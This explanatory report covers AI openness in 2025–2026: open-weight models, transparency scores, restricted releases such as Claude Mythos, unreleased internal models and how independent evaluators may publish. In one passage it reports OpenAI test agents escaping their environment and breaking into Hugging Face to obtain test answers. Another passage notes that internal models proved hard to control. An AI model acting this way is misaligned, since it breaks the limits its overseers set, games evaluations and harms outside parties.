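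OpenAI introduced o1 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store and that Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. R1's influence on other developers lasted longer than the initial reaction. Before R1, Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight family. By late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded, and several other Chinese companies were competing with it.

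On 31 January 2025 a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release some model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority.

### What OpenAI left out of GPT-OSS

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the two GPT-OSS models, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It disclosed more about them than about GPT-4, including their size, architecture and how much processor time their training took. It also let users read the models' full chain of thought, which it had hidden in o1.

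OpenAI did not release GPT-OSS's training data, training code or base models (the versions before post-training). AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* therefore groups GPT-OSS with models that come without "the process that produced them". Researchers cannot trace an error to the text that caused it, or compare the finished model with its base version to see what post-training changed.

GPT-OSS was also weaker than OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, which the company launched two days later. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score of general ability. The larger GPT-OSS model scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. An open-weight Qwen model, which Alibaba had released eleven days before GPT-OSS, scores 145.8. The margins of error are several points wide, so the comparison with Qwen is uncertain.

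### Are Meta's Muse models open?

Meta released some of its Muse models as open weights, but not from the start. In July 2025, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of very advanced AI broadly, but signalled that Meta would not open-source everything (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

Meta launched Muse Spark in its own apps in April 2026 and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) observed that this made the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, criticising American restrictions that he said benefited foreign laboratories.

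On 15 October 2026 Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The public had waited six months for it. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open weights to a surge in the cost of using AI and business customers' desire for control over their models.

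### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Other leading open models included Z.AI's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4 series and Alibaba's Qwen. The best American one was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the first closed model to match each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached its score 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did. By the same method, Ergo was 177 days behind.

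Other comparisons give different gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general ability and hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| What the test measures | How far open models trail |
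|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, secret questions | 8–10 months |

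The larger gap on secret questions suggests that open models' scores on public tests overstate their ability, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. Long tasks can also reveal weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a larger gap when models had to carry out a complete simulated attack than on narrower hacking tasks. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of these models' developers, quotes the institute's finding in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

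Moonshot deliberately accepted part of the gap in hacking ability. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from training to limit misuse. Moonshot says the released model solved 81% of the problems in one of its hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

It is not clear that the gap is closing. The AI Security Institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven by July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI's estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's figures for individual models on their release dates go up and down, with 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. All these comparisons leave out closed models that the public can't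 use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Few people can run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model on Agent Arena, on their own hardware. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the size of its 2.8 trillion parameters at 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is far too large for any home computer to run. The licence also requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

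### Models released with their data and code

Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases in August 2026, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A few organisations publish their training data along with their models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released the Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with their training data, code and snapshots from each stage of training. According to Ai2's paper *Olmo 3*, users can trace a model's behaviour back to the data and decisions that produced it. In Ai2's own tests, the largest reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text.

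| Release | Permission to use the weights | Training data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 2022 | Any use | Public | Public |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Listed harmful uses banned | Partly public | Public |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers only | Sources listed | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Any use | Withheld | Withheld |
| GPT-OSS, 2025 | Any use | Withheld | Withheld |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | Any use | Public | Public |

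Fully open models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. One of the largest is in the K2 Horizon family, which the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released in September 2026. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the model has 375 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fully open projects mostly come from nonprofits and publicly supported institutes, which have no lead over competitors to protect.

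### Is openness a strategy for companies that are behind?

Many people suspect that companies release weights only when they cannot win with a closed model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) calls AI companies' use of openness to compete "strategic market openness."

The suspicion makes economic sense because a company with the best model can charge for it, whereas a company with a weaker one loses few sales by giving it away and may attract users and engineers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, between May and September 2025.

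Several companies also became less open as their models improved. Meta released Llama while it trailed OpenAI, then kept Muse Spark closed once it had nearly caught up. Epoch AI scores Muse Spark at 155.1, compared with 157.7 for the best OpenAI model at the time and 149.9 for an open-weight model that Z.AI released the day before. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, according to ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max commercially but restricts commercial use of the largest version.

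But trailing competitors doesn't necessarily lead a company to release its models. Amazon's models trailed the leaders for years before it released any weights. Leaders have also released models openly, as Google did with BERT and T5. EleutherAI, BigScience and Ai2 released theirs for research. The pattern is also partly a result of the comparison itself, because the best current model is closed, so every company that releases weights is behind at least one other, whatever its reasons for releasing them.

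What a company sells explains more of these choices. Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, releases models because people need chips to run them. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers, IBM sells consulting, and Meta earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn theirs from their models. In July 2026, after the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive publicised a letter against restrictions on open models. Early signatories included Dell, IBM and Microsoft, which sell computers or cloud services. OpenAI and Google signed a day later.

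This explanation fits DeepSeek and Moonshot less well, because both sell access to models they also give away. State support helps them afford this. ITmedia describes a Chinese fund of about $8 billion that backs such companies. Open weights may also win foreign customers who would not send their data to servers in China. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories' models produced 73% of the text on OpenRouter in the latest week, though it also cites an analyst who doubts that open models will bring lasting revenue.

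A company that is behind therefore loses little by releasing its models openly, but it also needs some way to benefit from doing so. A clearer test would come if a Chinese company took the lead and had to decide whether to give away the best model in the world. RedMonk found that developers were already taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that their reasons for the delay had shifted from safety reviews to commercial concerns.

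## How much less is shared, by measurement?

OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave far fewer technical details than its GPT-3 paper, but those are two documents from one company. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure sharing more broadly by scoring what companies disclose, checking which models come with their training code, and counting papers. Their results consistently show that companies now say very little about how they build their strongest models, but are weaker evidence of how much more the companies used to say.

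### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and colleagues at other universities first published in October 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company and its flagship model, and award a point for every adequate disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort the current indicators into three groups:

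- **Upstream (34 indicators):** what went into the model, including training data, paid human labour, computing power, energy, code and cost.
- **Model (30):** its size and architecture, who can get access, its abilities and risks, and how the company released it.
- **Downstream (36):** who uses the model and for what, what the company forbids, and how it handles misuse.

Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussion. Each company then sees its results and can object or add information.

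| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 (10 companies) | 58 (14) | 40.7 (13) |

The rise in 2024 owed a lot to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports, which the researchers then published. Companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, in many cases only because they had been asked. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), scores rose in all three groups of indicators, and most of all upstream.

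In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven sent a report. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. The researchers compiled reports for six others they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those six. Part of that gap is probably a difference in openness. On six indicators that anyone can check from public material, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the other six averaged 3.5. The rest of the gap may reflect how much effort a company put into answering.

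### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

The average fell from 58 to 40.7, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers had rewritten the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones and only nine were unchanged. Many were stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

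The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025, with an average score of 21.5. Wan and colleagues give scores for both years for eight companies, whose average fell by about 6 points, from 52.9 to 47.1. The headline average fell by 17.

Those eight include IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses and whose scores rose sharply. The average score of the other six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) fell from 50.5 to 35. Meta and Mistral account for about 70% of the points lost. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

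The fairest comparison uses only the nine unchanged indicators, and on these some companies did retreat:

- AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 and declined to name one in 2025.
- Meta stated in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia processors. For Llama 4 it gave the type of processor and the total processor time, but not the number.

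These are small losses. Microsoft had announced its role at OpenAI years earlier, and Meta lost its point even though its figure for processor time is arguably more useful than the number it replaced. Nine indicators are also too few to estimate the size of the decline, but they make it unlikely that harder questions explain all of it.

The 2023 scores may be slightly too low as well, because the researchers searched without an AI agent that year, though companies could correct them. In 2025 the researchers searched both by hand and with an agent for the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company.

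The index also gives every indicator equal weight. A company gets one point for releasing its training code and one point for publishing its terms of use, which every company does. Two companies with the same total can therefore have disclosed information that is useful to different people. The upstream scores are more useful than the total to a researcher who wants to learn how a model works. Companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 upstream points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three or fewer, and Mistral scored zero.

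IBM earned all 34, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM said the model cost about $10 million in total, a small fraction of what a leading system costs, and the company had much less to lose by describing it.

### What system cards contain

OpenAI's results by subject indicate what has replaced the older kind of paper. The 2023 figures come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and the 2025 figures from Wan and colleagues. The questions changed between those years, so only large differences are informative.

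| Subject | GPT-4, 2023 | o3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 14% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size | 50% | 0% |
| Risks | 57% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 80% |

OpenAI scores at least as well as before for disclosing its model's risks and what it did about them, but it now scores zero for describing the model itself. This matches the purpose of a system card. Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models.

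The test results in these documents are also hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may reproduce memorized answers, so OpenAI's admission of such an overlap in the GPT-3 paper was valuable to readers.

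Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. DeepSeek and Meta showed the opposite pattern from OpenAI, each scoring 75% on basic information about its model and 20% on risks. A user who can download a model may therefore know its exact architecture but very little about its risks.

System cards can also become less detailed. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how the company used reviewers and automated filters to catch users who broke its rules, and when it would warn, suspend or ban them. Wan and colleagues found little about enforcement in the o3 system card beyond a remark that the model can refuse to make certain images. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late, which drew questions from British lawmakers, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

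Some companies explained why they withheld information, which bears on the dispute over motives. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It did not mention safety, although in 2023 it had said it held back research on capabilities to avoid speeding up AI progress. Since Anthropic used the same sentence each time, it may not give the full reason in every case.

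Google said it kept its computing power secret because the figures could give competitors an idea of its approach, and because "bad actors" could combine them with other details to find security weaknesses. The concern about competitors is easy to believe, but the security concern is weaker because a total amount of computing reveals very little that an attacker could use.

Wan and colleagues expected companies to score higher on training data disclosure once the EU's AI Act required them to publish summaries of that data. They wrote some of the new indicators to match the official template for these summaries. A company could therefore gain points by obeying the law without telling other researchers much more about how to build a model.

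### The AI Index on the most capable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics about AI, looks at models rather than companies. It concludes that "the most capable systems are also the least transparent", because their developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset size and the number of parameters. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without training code and only four had fully open code.

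Code is easy to count, but it is only one way of sharing a method. A detailed paper without code can be more useful than a program with no explanation. Companies also kept much of their code private before 2019, so a single year's figure does not show that sharing has declined. The link between ability and secrecy could have several causes, because the most capable models are the most dangerous to share, the most expensive to build and the most profitable to sell.

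Secrecy also distorts other statistics. Stanford HAI's web summary *Research and Development* notes that reported parameter counts stayed in the trillions while fewer developers reported them. A chart of reported sizes can level off because models have stopped growing or because the developers of the largest models have stopped reporting them. Wan and colleagues found the same problem with computing power. Developers disclose the least about it for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

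Stanford HAI also reports results from the Openness Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores each model on its licence, the availability of its weights and what its developer reveals about methods and data. Only Olmo 3 and K2 Think earned any points for disclosure of their pre-training data, although most of the other models in the comparison were open-weight, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5.

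### Start-ups that publish no papers

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint called "Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups". A unicorn is a private start-up worth more than $1 billion. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for questioning the reliability of medical research, had earlier criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for claims that no published research supported.

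The researchers searched for papers from 317 such companies, going back to 1998. They counted a paper only if the company had led the research, not if it had merely taken part. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports the main results:

- 166 companies, or 52.4%, had no qualifying paper.
- The companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%.
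- Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations.
- OpenAI alone received 39.4% of the citations, the Chinese face-recognition company Megvii 26.6% and Hugging Face 6.9%.
- A company's valuation had almost no relationship to its number of papers (a correlation of 0.017, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match).

Counting only research that a company led makes the companies look less active than they are. If a university group leads a project and three OpenAI researchers do much of the engineering, the paper is not counted for OpenAI. The rule is sensible for finding out who leads research, but large AI projects often have dozens of authors, and people who did not lead the work may still have been essential to it. The count may also credit companies with too much. Of the 1,988 company authors, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute,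 so some of the work credited to a company may have been done mainly on a campus.

The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now describe much of their work. OpenAI presented GPT-4 in a technical report, for instance. Leaving these out is reasonable for measuring whether other scientists have reviewed a company's claims, but the count misses much of what the public can learn, including from released software and weights. Very little of Hugging Face's work on model sharing, for example, would appear in a list of papers.

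The study is a limited measure of openness in AI. Its sample excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are not start-ups, and includes many companies that sell products built on other developers' models and may have no research to publish. The study also adds up results over many years, so it cannot show whether start-ups publish less than they once did. The figures for OpenAI are more informative. It was the most cited of all 317 start-ups on the basis of relatively few papers. Only eight of its researchers had five or more qualifying papers, at a company with about 4,500 employees.

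### Why the number of papers keeps rising

Measured by the total number of AI papers, more research is being shared. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks English-language articles, found that annual output grew by 119% in China and 35% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI publications kept growing in 2025.

Large companies contributed to the earlier growth. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that private companies made up about 10% of the participants in AI papers on arXiv, almost double their share ten years earlier. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) ranks Google and Microsoft first among companies for papers and citations since 2010. These counts end in or before 2023, the year Google began to delay papers, so they cannot show whether its new rules reduced its output.

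Even an up-to-date count of papers might not show that companies are sharing less. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) criticises an earlier study for counting companies' papers without measuring how much others cited them. Neither measure shows what the papers are about. For example, a laboratory might publish 100 papers one year, including one that explains how it built its best model. The next year it might publish 150, on medicine, mathematics and older or smaller models, but none on its best one. Its output would have risen by half even though it had stopped publishing the work other researchers most wanted.

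The same thing can happen across the whole field, because universities produce most AI papers while companies build more than 90% of notable models. Eastwood, summarising an article in *Science* for MIT Sloan, attributes the companies' advantage to computing power and data. If the developers of all 95 notable models of 2025 had each withheld one paper, the world's total for that year would have been about 0.01% lower.

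## Who sees the most capable models first, and who may report on them?

Disclosure scores and paper counts mostly cover models that a company has released. In 2026 the leading companies also had stronger models that only selected organisations, or only their own staff, could use. What the public learns about these models depends on which outsiders a company gives access to and what it lets them publish.

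In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, giving everyone the smallest version first and the largest last. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can instead start with the strongest version and choose who gets it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.AI all released models to selected users first.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human security researchers.

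People who maintain software can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model.

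Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The company then invited about 150 more organisations.

Giving partners early access to Mythos is close to responsible disclosure in computer security. The partners' products are very widely used, so their patches protect many people who never had access to the model. But organisations that write their own software and were not invited had to wait. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic was not simply keeping the model from rivals. However, these two companies could only use the model and did not get its weights.

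Anthropic did not fully control access either. According to its notices about *Claude Mythos 5.2* and earlier versions, the June update (Mythos 5) was unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls.

### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic said?

Few people could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic complained that Anthropic described a powerful model that others could not evaluate, and that it was unclear how much humans had helped to find the flaws.

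The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got to test Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text, and a much larger improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. It called the model "a step up" from earlier ones. But the journalist Tom Quinn points out that AISI could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

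In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI separated two skills that the debate often ran together:

- **Exploiting flaws.** The improvement was real and large. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5.
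- **Finding flaws.** The practical gain was unclear. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws, but spending on the search had also risen sharply.

The 10,000 flaws are therefore good evidence that the programme was useful, but weaker evidence that Mythos was uniquely good at finding them. Anthropic's claim partly held up under review. No disaster followed GPT-5.5's launch, but that doesn't settle much, since GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos at exploiting flaws.

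On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic later updated both families after complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such safeguards inevitably inconvenience some honest users, because a security engineer and a criminal may make the same request.

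### How Mythos compares with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Sample texts and a list of feared uses | Working attacks in tests; thousands of flaws in real software |
| What the developer withheld | Larger models' weights, training code and most of the data | The weights, the training method and all public use |
| Who got early access | Four university research groups | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more |
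| Chance of replication | High; two students managed it in six months | Low for students, high for rival companies |
| Commercial interest | Indirect; OpenAI had no product to sell | Direct; Anthropic sells access to its models |
| End point | All weights public after nine months | A similar model on sale after two months, with safeguards; Mythos still restricted |

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, because it could test whether a program broke into a computer, while OpenAI was predicting how people might react to fake text. Defenders could also use the delay to patch software.

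However, rivals were about as close behind as they had been in 2019. GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos on some tests. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated for hacking skills, anyone could download a similarly skilled model by about November 2026. Anthropic's restriction could thus give defenders some extra months, but it could not permanently keep attackers from getting the same ability.

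The commercial motive is harder to assess. Holding back the model cost Anthropic sales to the public, but calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Partners who used up their credits had to pay, at a price the guide site claudefa.st lists as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to the same site, Anthropic published a system card of about 244 pages for the model, though most readers of the card could not try the model themselves.

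The GPT-2 and Mythos releases differ most in who ends up with access. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 but then released it to everyone, so researchers could eventually check OpenAI's claims. Anthropic has not promised to publish Mythos's weights, and later Mythos versions remain limited to vetted organisations. Most outsiders can study only the public product, whose safeguards may hide the abilities they want to measure.

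OpenAI has since taken a similar approach. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it announced a broad release but initially limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that they were careful.

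### Models that never leave the company

Some models do not reach even selected customers. In an August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agents and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had also finished training a Model 3 and a Model 4 by October.

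By November staff were debating whether this should become the rule. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

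One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders would get some of the benefit through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Restricting access would keep the models away from criminals and make it harder for competitors to train their own systems on the models' answers.

Withholding a model from release does not prevent accidents inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell how representative they are, but neither company denied the problem in its reply.

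The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports the spokesperson's point. OpenAI was testing AI agents that ran on one public and one unreleased model. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

Fortune (2026) published an argument that the public knows about such failures only because companies choose to report them, and that no independent institution would have discovered these. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep this case secret. An incident confined to a company's own computers would have no outside victim to report it. California's SB 53 would require the company to report a critical incident, but only to officials.

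Unreleased models also make public measurements of progress less reliable. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a small public model, estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. An outside evaluator later estimated 1.9, because it could include unreleased models.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

That evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Companies increasingly offer such evaluators access in place of public disclosure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish reasoned conclusions.

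Outside evaluation only works if evaluators can publish conclusions a company dislikes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people who knew about the talks. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

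The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted confidential information removed but did not want approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

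Actual terms have varied a good deal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded OpenAI's rules for the previous generation of models. METR states the terms of its Anthropic reviews in the reviews themselves, including *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the three-tier system that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

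| Arrangement | Who decided what to publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, tests of a released model, 2025 | The evaluator |
| OpenAI, tests before release, 2025 | The evaluator, but only with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic, METR's review of its misalignment risks, 2026 | METR, but Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic, METR's study of its research speed, 2026 | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything not public |
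| Anthropic, lowest tier from October 2026 | The evaluator, but only with Anthropic's permission |
| Anthropic, top tier from October 2026 | METR; Anthropic may redact only narrow categories |

The veto over the misalignment review did not matter in that case. Anthropic made no redactions, and after the company commented, Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording, clarified some points and improved a method. OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 had accepted a similar veto in 2019. Readers can be fairly confident in a critical report published under such terms, but they cannot know whether other reports were withheld.

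Under the top tier, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the permitted redactions are customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Evaluators still depend on companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privilege "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. The same month, leading companies signed a one-page accord at the White House in which they promised independent evaluation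 but did not specify how it should work.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how depending on companies for access can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave and stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

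### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is the clearest test so far of replacing publication with trusted evaluators. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

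Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for that figure as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of the number. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

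Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledged that much of the omitted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

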